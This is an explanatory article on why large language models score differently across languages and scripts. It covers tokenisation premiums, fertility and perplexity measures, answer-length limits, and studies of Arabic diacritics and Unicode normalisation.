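# How language and script affect the benchmark scores of large language models

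## Writing systems, tokens and what a benchmark score is taken to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and usually report the percentage that a model gets right. When a model takes the same benchmark in several languages, its scores differ, often with English at or near the top. Scores can also differ when the same language is written in different ways, such as with or without accents, or in Latin letters instead of its usual ones. These differences partly reflect what the model can do, but they also come from how computers encode text, how people made the questions and how the scoring works, and the percentages alone don't separate these causes.

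The amount of text available in a language matters. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages of poorer countries have little presence online despite hundreds of millions of speakers. But a model learns a language only through its written form, which varies in ways that have little to do with the number of speakers.

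### Languages, scripts and spelling

A script is a set of written characters, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari (the script of Hindi). Many languages may share a script. For example, Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian each use a different subset of Cyrillic, according to *Unicode Script Property* (2025) from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard by which computers represent text. A language may also use several scripts. Turkish moved from Arabic script to Latin, and Japanese mixes Chinese characters, two sets of syllable signs and some Latin letters. Rewriting a text in another script without translating it is called transliteration, or romanisation when the new script is Latin.

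Orthography, a narrower term, means the spelling conventions for writing one language in a script. Charles Darwin University's glossary entry *orthography* also includes capitalisation, word breaks and punctuation. British *colour* and American *color* follow different orthographies of the same language in the same script.

Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, comes in 122 variants, each labelled with a code for the language and a code for the script. *MLAIRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating multilingual search, takes a list from Belebele in which arb_Arab is Standard Arabic in Arabic script and arb_Latn is the same language in Latin script. The labels don't record orthography, so Arabic text would be labelled arb_Arab with or without vowel marks.

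Scripts differ in how much of a spoken word they record. An alphabet has letters for both consonants and vowels, so English *rat* has three letters for three sounds. An abjad has letters for the consonants and mostly leaves the reader to supply the vowels. Comrie's *Writing Systems* gives the example of the Hebrew word פה, spelled with the letters p and h, which readers pronounce *po* ("here") or *pe* ("mouth") depending on the sentence. In an abugida, the basic letter is a consonant, and the writer attaches a sign to it for the vowel. The Thai letter ม stands for m; มิ is *mi* and มุ is *mu*. Without a vowel sign, the letter usually carries an "inherent" vowel, so ม is often *mo*. (Comrie calls abjads "consonantal" and abugidas "alphasyllabic".) Chinese characters stand for units of meaning, so 湖 "lake" and 壶 "pot" are written differently although both are pronounced *hú*.

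A writing system's type depends on the language as well as the script. Arabic script is an abjad when used to write Arabic, but the versions used for Uyghur and Kurdish show every vowel, which makes them alphabets.

A diacritic is a mark added to a letter to show a vowel, a tone or another distinction. Diacritics can settle the Hebrew ambiguity by distinguishing פֹּה (*po*) from פֶּה (*pe*). Most everyday Hebrew and Arabic omits these marks, which appear mainly in scripture and in books for children and learners. Diacritisation means adding the marks to text that lacks them, and fully diacritised text has all of them. Removing diacritics does more harm in some languages than in others, since Hebrew newspapers normally omit vowel marks but Thai is misspelt without its vowel signs.

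### From characters to tokens

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, and many accented letters can be encoded in two ways. The letter á can be the single code point U+00E1 or a plain a (U+0061) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301). The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares code points treats them as different strings.

Normalisation removes this difference by converting all text to one of the two encodings. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines NFC, which uses the combined character where one exists, and NFD, which splits it into letter and mark. Both also put multiple marks on a letter into a fixed order, since a q with a dot above and a dot below could otherwise have either dot first. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* advises that programs should always treat such equivalent strings as equal. A scoring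 program that doesn't do this can reject a correct answer because the model produced one encoding of á and the answer key contains the other. Every form of normalisation leaves plain English text unchanged because it has no accents, so a developer who tests a scoring program only on English would never notice the fault. Normalisation does not turn á into a, however, so an answer that lacks its accent still fails to match.

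A tokeniser is a program that cuts stored text into tokens, the units that a model reads or writes. A token can be as short as one byte or as long as a whole word. Developers usually build the tokeniser before they train the model, often by a method called byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes (the units of computer storage, of which a character takes one or more) and counts which two neighbours occur together most often in a large sample of text. It joins that pair into a new token, then repeats the counting and joining until the vocabulary reaches a size that the developers chose. The tokeniser applies the same joins in the same order to new text. A frequent word such as *because* will probably end up as one token, but the misspelling *becuase* was too rare in the sample to be joined into one, so it is split into several, perhaps *bec*, *u* and *ase*.

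The same thing happens to a correctly spelled word if its language was scarce in the sample, or if the word carries marks that most writers leave out. In their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) report that tokenisers serving many languages tend to give well-resourced languages in Latin script longer, more informative tokens, while breaking many other scripts into short fragments. This raises token counts, complicates perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and scatters what the model learns. Shani and colleagues add that where writers use diacritics only sometimes, spell inconsistently or switch between scripts, one meaning appears in several written forms.

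### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets for training and testing models. (A labelled dataset pairs examples with the right answers, such as sentences with their translations.) Most attempts to define the term precisely go back to *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), in which Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data each had. They measured labelled data by counting datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, and unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages. They treated each dataset as one unit whatever its size, because tasks differ too much in how many examples they need.

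| Class | Name | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Navajo | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
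| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have virtually no text to learn from. Class 1 languages have some text but almost no labelled data, and class 2 languages have a small set of labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but comparatively little labelled data, and class 4 languages differ from class 5 mainly in having less labelled data. Class 5 contains only seven languages. A language's number of speakers does not reliably predict its class. Joshi and colleagues open by comparing two national languages. One, with 29 million native speakers, had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while the other, with 18 million, had 5,500 articles and two entries.

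Researchers still use the classes but often merge them into fewer groups. For example, *MLAIRE* labels classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 high-resource.

Some of the criticism concerns how a language's data is counted. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text it has, and proposes a count from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), some languages changed class once the count included datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. *BYOL* (2026) replaces both of the original counts with the number of words in a filtered collection of web text. Its low-resource tier runs from 5 million to 2 billion words, so one language in the tier can have 400 times as much text as another. The boundaries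 also move as people publish more, and *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on machine translation for 1,600 languages, calls the definition "somewhat arbitrary, or at the very least, highly dynamic".

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) raises a problem that a better count would not solve. It examined how 150 papers from 2017 to 2023 used the term "low-resource" and found no agreed definition. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited political and economic neglect, a shortage of speakers or experts, missing software, and how much say a community has in what others build for it. Languages in the same class can differ on these criteria. Cherokee and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, are both in class 1, but Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers and the support of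 a state. Yet Cherokee has better digital support. More data would help Kalaallisut in a way that it would not help Cherokee, which mainly needs new speakers.

A more practical objection for reading benchmark scores is that the label hides differences in writing. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, criticises researchers for treating low-resource languages as one group and overlooking their differences in word structure, diacritics and available data. The Joshi classes are also assigned to languages, regardless of script. Arabic has a great deal of text, but romanised Standard Arabic has very little, and a single class for "Arabic" hides this difference. For script variants that have no class, *MLAIRE* instead uses a rule based on the number of translated sentence pairs.

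### Questions and scoring rules

Researchers can make a translated benchmark for a new language by translating questions from another language, usually English. They can also make a native benchmark by writing questions in the language itself or collecting them from a source such as local school examinations. A benchmark is parallel if every language gets the same questions, so most parallel benchmarks, including Belebele, are translated.

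With parallel questions, a score gap between Hindi and English cannot come from one language having been given harder questions, but translation can introduce errors, and the topics remain those of the original test. Native questions suit the language and its speakers better, but scores of 60% on a Korean law examination and 70% on a Swahili geography test are weak evidence of which language the model handles better. A dual-script test, which presents the same questions in the same language in two scripts, is the most closely controlled comparison, but it can isolate only the effect of the script.

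In a multiple-choice test, the scoring program checks which option the model picked or gave the highest probability, so spelling hardly affects the score, but guessing does. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% then corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and 70% to knowing 60%. Under this simple assumption, a model with these scores in two languages knows three times as many answers in the higher-scoring language, though its score there is less than twice as high.

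Random guessing is not always the right baseline. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, reached an accuracy of 0.367. This was better than chance but did not beat the majority-class baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common answer and requires no knowledge of the particular language.

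When the model writes its own answer, luck helps much less, but it is harder to decide what counts as correct. Exact match accepts only an answer identical to the reference, so an answer can be marked wrong for an extra word, a missing accent or an alternative spelling. More lenient methods give partial credit for shared words, or have a person or a second model judge the answer. The second model may be weak in the language it is grading.

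### What a low score leaves open

Psychologists and, increasingly, AI researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. A low score on such a benchmark may be irrelevant or misleading too.

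Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of free-answer questions in English and 50% on their translation into Hausa, a language of West Africa. The model may have learnt some facts from English text that it cannot produce when asked in Hausa. It may have a poor grasp of Hausa and misread the questions. The written form may be unfamiliar, particularly if the test uses Arabic script, which Hausa writers now use only occasionally, instead of Latin. The translator may have chosen the wrong word in some questions. Or the scoring rule may be too strict. Standard Hausa spelling has a hooked letter ɗ that many people type as a plain d, and exact match rejects the plain version. Unicode normalisation would not help, because ɗ is a separate letter that does not decompose into d and a mark.

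These causes call for different remedies, from more training text to a corrected answer key, but a researcher can't tell from the 50% alone which cause is responsible. The causes also tend to occur together. When a language has little text online, a model has fewer facts and less grammar to learn from, the tokeniser has fewer spellings to join, and fewer speakers have probably checked the benchmark. To tell the causes apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, such as the script or the scoring rule, and see whether the score changes.

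## Analysis of encoding: how script changes token counts and perplexity

Researchers can study part of a script's effect without asking a model any questions. They run human translations of the same sentences through a tokeniser and count the tokens in each language. The method takes little computation and covers hundreds of languages. Token counts for sentences with the same meaning can differ more than tenfold between languages.

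### From letters to bytes to tokens

Most software stores text in UTF-8, an encoding that turns each Unicode code point into one to four bytes. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte. Accented Latin letters take two, as do Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic ones, while Devanagari letters and most Chinese characters take three. A Hindi vowel sign is a separate code point and takes another three. "I drink water" comes out as follows:

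| Language | Sentence | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I drink water | 13 | 13 |
| Russian | Я пью воду | 10 | 18 |
| Hindi | मैं पानी पीता हूँ | 17 | 45 |
| Chinese | 我喝水 | 3 | 9 |

A Chinese character takes as many bytes as a Hindi letter, but the Chinese sentence has only three characters. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, using FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that people translated into 200 languages. The text took 0.93 times as many bytes in Simplified Chinese as in English, 1.89 times as many in Bulgarian and 3.94 times as many in Shan, a language of Myanmar.

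Byte-pair encoding starts from these bytes. In English the first join produces a pair of letters, while in Hindi it takes two joins to rebuild a single three-byte letter and more to build syllables and words. The most frequent pairs are joined first, so a vocabulary shared by many languages has whole words for the languages with the most text and may lack even whole letters for those with the least. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Petrov and colleagues found a single token for the string *rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint*, while the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why" took six tokens. GPT-4's tokeniser used nine tokens for a Shan word meaning "you", which consists of one consonant and three marks.

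Most of English's share of the vocabulary does little to shorten English text. Petrov and colleagues calculate that a third of GPT-4's vocabulary would be enough to encode the English sentences with only 10% more tokens, because the tokens added later represent rarer and rarer words.

Training a tokeniser on the same amount of text in every language does not fully even out token counts. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained new tokenisers on parallel text, with one language for each script and vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. Token counts still differed between scripts at every vocabulary size. Languages in Latin script also benefit from one another's text because many share spellings such as *hotel*, whereas only Korean uses 호텔.

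### Token counts from 2023 to 2026

Petrov and colleagues compared languages by dividing the number of tokens in a sentence by the number in its translation, a ratio they called the premium. Relative to English, GPT-4's tokeniser had a premium of about 1.6 for Italian, 3 for Arabic and 15 for Shan. Ahia and colleagues independently found that some languages needed up to five times as many tokens as those in Latin script. Both studies describe a tokeniser that OpenAI has since replaced.

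Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) repeated the measurement for nine tokenisers and 25 Indian language-script combinations in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*. They work at a startup with its own tokeniser, but compared only tokenisers published by others. The table gives some of their ratios to English. GPT-5 uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o, and Sarvam is an Indian AI company.

| Language (script) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
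|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Malayalam (Malayalam) | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Kashmiri (Devanagari) | 4.83 | 2.20 | 1.74 | 1.93 |
| Kashmiri (Arabic) | 4.58 | 2.58 | 7.25 | 2.33 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 2.06 | 1.78 |

Larger vocabularies have greatly helped most of these languages, but Santali did slightly worse under GPT-4o's tokeniser than under GPT-4's. The Santali sentences contain the same bytes in every column, so the drop from 13.72 to 1.81 must come from the developers' choices, not from the Ol Chiki script. The two Kashmiri rows support the same conclusion. The Arabic-script version needs about four times as many tokens as the Devanagari version under Sarvam-1, but only 17% more under GPT-4o. Latin script does not guarantee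 a low count either, as Mizo shows.

Arimbur and colleagues also compared native script with romanised text in 12 South Asian languages. With GPT-4's tokeniser, romanised text took 25% to 53% as many tokens as native script. With GPT-4o's, the token counts were about equal in most languages, and with Sarvam-30B's, romanised text took more tokens in ten of the eleven Indian languages. A 2023 finding that a model handles romanised Hindi more efficiently may therefore no longer hold. The comparison leaves out Claude and Gemini because Anthropic and Google do not publish their tokenisers.

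### Fertility

An older measure, fertility, is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = *T* / *W*

where *T* is the number of tokens in a text and *W* the number of words. It needs no translations, but a word does not hold the same amount of meaning in every language. Turkish *evlerimizde* means "in our houses". If a tokeniser splits it into *ev*, *ler*, *imiz* and *de*, its fertility is 4, against 1 for an English phrase of three single-token words. Yet the Turkish takes only a third more tokens to express the same thing. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) makes this point about Malayalam, whose words can carry a string of endings for tense, gender and person. Ahia and colleagues avoided fertility partly because many of their languages lacked software for finding word boundaries.

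Fertility works better for comparing two spellings of the same words. Adding vowel marks to Arabic, for example, leaves *W* unchanged but usually raises *T*.

### Perplexity and its alternatives

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its negative log-likelihood for a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. This is close to zero for a token that the model expected and large for a surprising one. For a sentence of *T* tokens, the total is

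*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*tᵢ* | *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Perplexity averages this total over the tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(*L* / *T*)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Suppose a model's total loss is 60 nats on an English sentence and also on its Hindi translation, so it predicts the two equally well. If the tokeniser splits the English into 20 tokens, the perplexity is exp(60/20) = exp(3), or about 20.1. If it splits the Hindi into 40 tokens, the perplexity is exp(60/40) = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The Hindi looks much easier because many of the extra tokens are bytes that complete a letter begun by an earlier token, and these are easy to predict.

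Dividing by the number of characters or bytes removes the token count from the formula but makes the result depend on the script. Sixty nats is 86.6 bits (60 divided by ln 2). The English sentence might have 60 characters and 60 bytes. The Hindi might also have 60 characters but take 160 bytes, because 50 of them are three-byte letters and vowel signs and the other 10 are single-byte spaces. A Chinese translation might have 20 characters, 60 bytes and 15 tokens.

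| | Total | Perplexity | Bits per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 nats | 20.1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Hindi | 60 nats | 4.5 | 1.44 | 0.54 |
| Chinese | 60 nats | 54.6 | 4.33 | 1.44 |

The model does equally well in all three languages, but every measure except the total makes one language look different from the other two. Perplexity and bits per byte are lowest for Hindi, and bits per character makes Chinese look three times as hard as English.

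*Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports that GPT-2, trained almost entirely on English, had a lower (better) perplexity on the Russian sentences of FLORES-200 (9.45) than on the English ones (49.77). But its total loss per sentence was higher in Russian (249 nats) than in English (99 nats). These figures imply roughly 110 tokens per Russian sentence and 25 per English one. On a separate grammar test with a chance score of 50%, the model scored 97% in English and 43% in Russian.

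The same study compared 50 small models from a related project, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes, using the same translated text throughout. Rankings by perplexity correlated strongly with the number of tokens (−0.93), and rankings by bits per byte with the number of bytes (−0.94). The total did not correlate significantly with tokens, bytes or characters. For BLOOM, a multilingual model whose training data is documented, perplexity ranked Russian first among four languages, although Russian made up 0% of the training data. Only the total ranked the languages in the order of their training shares.

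Total bits can be compared across languages only on parallel text, because longer passages have higher totals. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) therefore proposed bits per English character, which divides each language's total by the length of the English version. Since the divisor is the same for every language, the ranking of languages doesn't change.

Even so, the total has weaknesses. As *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) points out, a higher total can mean that the model predicted a sentence less well or that the translation contains more information. The total also depends on how the translation is worded. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) compared English sentences with four German versions of each. For about half the sentences, the English score fell between the German ones, so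 which language looked harder depended on the version chosen. They used averages per token and per character, not totals, but the argument applies to totals too.

This is less of a problem for a large test. Poelman and de Lhoneux's ranking, averaged over about 2,000 sentences, was stable in the original data. It changed only when they sorted the versions so that one set had the easiest wording of every sentence and another had the hardest. *Apples to Apples?* tried a similar sorting with totals and two independent translations, and English stayed ahead of German. Rankings were unstable with up to 100 sentences and became stable at around 500.

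Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that bits per byte depends on the tokeniser. An untrained model gives each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so its total loss on a text of *T* tokens is *T* × ln *V*. A larger vocabulary lowers *T* and raises ln *V*, but the two changes do not cancel, so untrained models with different vocabularies get different scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which describes a widely used evaluation program, treats the measure as independent of the tokeniser.

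For a fixed text, bits per byte is total bits divided by a constant, so this objection also applies to total bits. By the same formula, an untrained multilingual model assigns a sentence of 40 tokens twice as many total bits as a sentence of 20. Heavier splitting therefore makes a language look harder when measured in total bits, the reverse of its effect on perplexity. Training should reduce this bias as the model learns to predict the later bytes of a letter, but perhaps not for a language with very little training data. Total bits on parallel text is not neutral, but it is the safest of these measures.

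### How longer sequences affect a test

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. When Ahia and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, the limit was 4,096 tokens for the prompt and the answer together. Including worked examples in the prompt improved results on all their tasks in most languages, but in a news-summarising task, most of the Telugu and Amharic questions left no room for even one. A table comparing each language's best score would therefore partly reflect that English had worked examples and Telugu did not.

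Context windows have since grown enough to fit a short multiple-choice question in any language, but the limit still matters for tests on long documents. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, a window holds a fifth as much Odia text as English, and about 7% as much Santali.

Limits on answer length are easier to overlook. Suppose an evaluator stops every answer at 512 tokens, and a typical worked solution in English takes 300. If Arimbur and colleagues' ratios for GPT-4o carry over, the same solution takes 471 tokens in Hindi, 546 in Marathi and about 1,500 in Odia. The Marathi and Odia answers would be cut off before the result, and the scoring program would mark them wrong even if the reasoning was good.

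Companies also charge by the token. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost 56,640 rupees in English and 283,601 in Odia. At the same ratio, a research group with a fixed budget could run about a fifth as many questions in Odia as in English, so its Odia score would be less precise.

### Intrinsic difficulty or design choices

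Shani and colleagues surveyed research on grammar, vocabulary and script to ask whether some languages are inherently harder for models or whether developers' choices make them so. They conclude that inherent difficulty is rarely the cause. Much of their evidence is that gaps between languages shrink when researchers hold a technical choice constant. For example, an early study of 21 languages found that models did worse on those whose words take many different endings. Later studies found a much weaker effect when they used tokenisers that kept the endings whole, or adjusted the amount of training data for the number of bytes each script needs. The adjustment matters because a gigabyte of Hindi contains less content than a gigabyte of English, so a model trained on a gigabyte of each has less Hindi to learn from.

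Shani and colleagues also blame interference between very different languages that share one model's parameters. They recommend balancing training data by content, designing tokenisers for particular scripts and considering alternatives to UTF-8.

The argument is convincing for token counts, where a change of tokeniser cut Santali's ratio from 13.72 to 1.81. It is less complete for the rest of the gap, because the survey does not estimate how much each choice explains, and the gap may shrink without disappearing. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that endangered languages, or those with unsettled spelling, may behave differently from the languages in most of the studies.

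Some of the difference in length comes from the writing systems. Petrov and colleagues examined CANINE, a model that reads one code point at a time, so the number of bytes per character does not affect its counts. The same text still took 4.58 times as many code points in Shan as in Cantonese. But a longer text is not necessarily harder to learn.

The survey's advice on measurement is weaker, because it recommends per-character or per-byte measures as more robust than perplexity while noting elsewhere that script distorts these too. The experiments in *Apples to Apples?* suggest that, for comparisons between languages, these measures are about as distorted as perplexity.

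### Token counts and accuracy

None of these measurements shows that a model gives worse answers because a tokeniser splits a language heavily. Arimbur and colleagues did not test the quality of answers, and *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenisers, warns that its fairness measures capture the overhead of tokenisation, not differences in ability. Ahia and colleagues found that speakers of heavily split languages tended to get poorer results, but such languages often also have less training text, which alone could explain the difference.

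Schaeffer and Koyejo looked for a link between how well a model predicts text, measured in bits per byte, and its benchmark scores. They compared 85 versions of one model, trained on the same documents with different tokenisers. The strongest correlation between bits per byte and a benchmark score was −0.30, on a set of mathematics problems, which explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores. A tokeniser that helps a model predict text may therefore do little to improve its benchmark scores.

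Heavy splitting goes with much better scores on spelling and text-editing tasks. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) asked models to spell out words and to insert, delete, replace or swap characters in a word or words in a sentence. One task is to add a *b* after every *e* in *there*, giving *thebreb*. The instructions were in English and the examples in the language being tested. Average fertility across the study's five tokenisers was 1.32 for English and 7.69 for Amharic, Ethiopia's main language, with most Amharic characters taking three tokens each. The results below, in per cent, are for Meta's Llama 3.3. Tamazight, a Berber language of North Africa, is written here in its own Tifinagh script.

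| Text | Average of 12 tasks | Inserting a character | Inserting a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.2 | 13.5 | 96.6 |
| Amharic | 96.4 | 97.8 | 92.8 |
| Tamazight | 95.6 | 97.8 | 94.3 |
| Santali | 95.2 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| English in Amharic letters | 98.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| English split into bytes | 39.4 | 20.9 | 1.4 |

Edman and colleagues suspect that the model did well in Amharic because it has learned so little of the language. A model that has learned English tends to write real words, even when the correct answer is a non-word such as *thebreb*. The last two rows test this explanation. Replacing each English letter with an Amharic one hid the language and raised the score to 98%. Feeding the model ordinary English in single bytes left the language recognisable, and the score fell to 39.4%, so small tokens alone do not explain the Amharic result.

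The second control is imperfect because the model had rarely seen English in that form and sometimes produced endless repetitions. The model also did somewhat better with this form than with normal English on most of the character tasks, so finer splitting may help a little. Separating the effects requires varying the splitting while keeping the text readable to the model, as in the retokenisation test of LingOly-TOO, a benchmark of linguistics puzzles in disguised spelling.

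The pattern had exceptions. Both sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, scored lower in Amharic than in English, and the smaller one scored only 41.9%. Hindi, which the tokenisers split more than twice as heavily as English, had the lowest average score of the eight main languages for all the Gemma and Llama models tested.

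## Experiments that add or remove diacritics

An Arabic sentence is correct with or without its vowel marks, so a researcher can add or delete them while keeping the language, script and answer key the same. The marks carry some information, since they can distinguish *kātib* ("writer") from *kātab* ("he corresponded"), which have the same letters. Adding marks could therefore help a model by removing ambiguity, or hurt it by making familiar words look strange.

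### Arabic questions with and without marks

*Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three versions of the same Arabic multiple-choice questions. The stripped version had no diacritics, the original version kept any marks already in the text, and the fully diacritised version had marks on nearly every word. The questions came from ArabicMMLU (14,455 questions from school examinations), ArabCulture (3,482 on the cultures of 13 Arab countries) and AraTrust (522 on trustworthiness).

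Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 62.8% on the original text, 62.7% on text stripped of diacritics and 56.2% on fully diacritised text. Full diacritisation lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on ArabicMMLU and 9.9 on AraTrust, but only 1.6 on ArabCulture, probably because most models already scored low there. Eight of the nine models scored between about 35% and 45% on ArabCulture's original text, and the lowest of those scores may be close to chance.

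Stripping diacritics looks harmless partly because only about one line in six had any to remove. Inoue and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 3,120 questions that contained at least one. Scores averaged 67.4% for the original text, 67.0% for stripped text and 59.2% for fully diacritised text. Stripping made little difference overall, though it cut the average score of Jais, an Arabic model with 13 billion parameters, by 2.1 points and raised the ArabicMMLU score of AceGPT, another Arabic model, by one point. Inoue and colleagues suggest that developers, many of whom have long stripped diacritics from Arabic, may not need to.

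Full diacritisation matters more, although few benchmarks use it. In a collection of Arabic texts that Inoue and colleagues describe, 1.3% of words in news articles had diacritics, compared with 82.6% in children's books. A model that scores well on ArabicMMLU could still be a poor choice for a children's reading tutor.

Wrongly added diacritics may account for part of the drop in scores. The program that added them gets 88.9% of words right, so a 20-word question would contain about two wrongly marked words, and a wrong mark can turn one word into another. But all the models were given the same text, and GPT-4o's score fell only from 80.8% to 79.4% on ArabicMMLU and rose slightly on AraTrust. The errors therefore left most questions answerable, at least for a strong model. They may have affected weaker models more, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, whose score fell from 56.4% to 42.5%. Testing the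 models on questions diacritised by hand would show how much the errors lowered their scores.

### Whether heavier splitting explains the loss

Diacritics greatly increase the number of tokens per word, and Inoue and colleagues suggest that this is why Jais did so badly. If this were the main cause, scores should fall most for the models that split diacritised words into the most tokens. The table shows each model's token counts, which come from a separate set of texts, alongside its ArabicMMLU scores. The last column gives the difference in score between the original and fully diacritised versions.

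| Model | Tokens per word, stripped | Tokens per word, full | Score, original | Score, full | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.3 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 1.4 |
| ALLaM | 1.4 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 64.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 62.4 | 56.6 | 5.8 |
| Jais 2 | 1.9 | 10.1 | 58.7 | 50.9 | 7.8 |
| Aya Expanse | 2.2 | 7.8 | 59.2 | 50.7 | 8.5 |
| Fanar | 2.4 | 6.7 | 65.3 | 55.6 | 9.7 |
| AceGPT-v2 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 57.0 | 46.1 | 10.9 |
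| Jais | 1.9 | 9.3 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 56.4 | 42.5 | 13.9 |

Qwen3 splits fully diacritised words into more tokens than Llama does but lost less than half as many points. Jais 2 also splits them into more tokens than Jais does and lost fewer points. AceGPT and Llama have identical token counts, yet on AraTrust Llama lost 21.4 points and AceGPT lost 10.4. Across the nine models, the correlation between tokens per diacritised word and points lost on ArabicMMLU is only about 0.12.

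Another possible explanation is that a diacritised word shares few tokens with its plain form, so the model cannot use what it learned from the plain form. Inoue and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of tokens that the two forms share by the number that appear in either. The overlap was lowest for ALLaM, at 0.01, and highest for Llama and AceGPT, at 0.13. If low overlap were the cause, ALLaM's score should have fallen more than theirs, but it fell much less. Inoue and colleagues also compared the vectors that represent each word in the models' first layer. Fanar's vectors changed relatively little when diacritics were added, but its score still fell by 9.7 points.

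The study covered only nine models, which differ in training data and general ability, so it could have missed a real effect of splitting. Splitting may lower every model's score, but it does not explain why some scores fall so much more than others. Training on diacritised text may matter more. ALLaM's vocabulary has 954 tokens containing diacritics, compared with 92 for GPT-4o and 77 for Llama, so the text used to build its tokeniser probably contained more diacritics. The study did not measure how much diacritised text each model was trained on. Researchers could test splitting directly by giving a model plain Arabic cut into as many pieces as the diacritised version.

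### Inconsistent encoding and stripped text

Some developers remove diacritics when they preprocess text for a model. In the opinion paper *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*, Gorman and Pinter (2025) argue that developers should keep diacritics in most cases and always apply one form of Unicode normalisation. Their evidence is a series of case studies, only some of which include measurements.

The clearest measurement comes from the Hindi Dependency Treebank, a collection of sentences labelled with their grammatical structure. It contains two encodings of the word for "flood", one with a letter and the dot below it as a single code point, the other with them as two. Gorman and Pinter trained the same parser on the treebank before and after normalisation, which makes such encodings uniform. After normalisation, the parser correctly identified both the governing word and the grammatical relation for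 87.38% of words, up from 87.09%, which is about 2% fewer errors. The gain is small, but normalisation takes almost no effort, and a reader would not have seen anything wrong with the original text.

Some text processing removes the invisible characters that Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala use to control whether neighbouring consonants merge into one sign. The vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, lacks these characters, presumably because a processing step deleted them from its training text.

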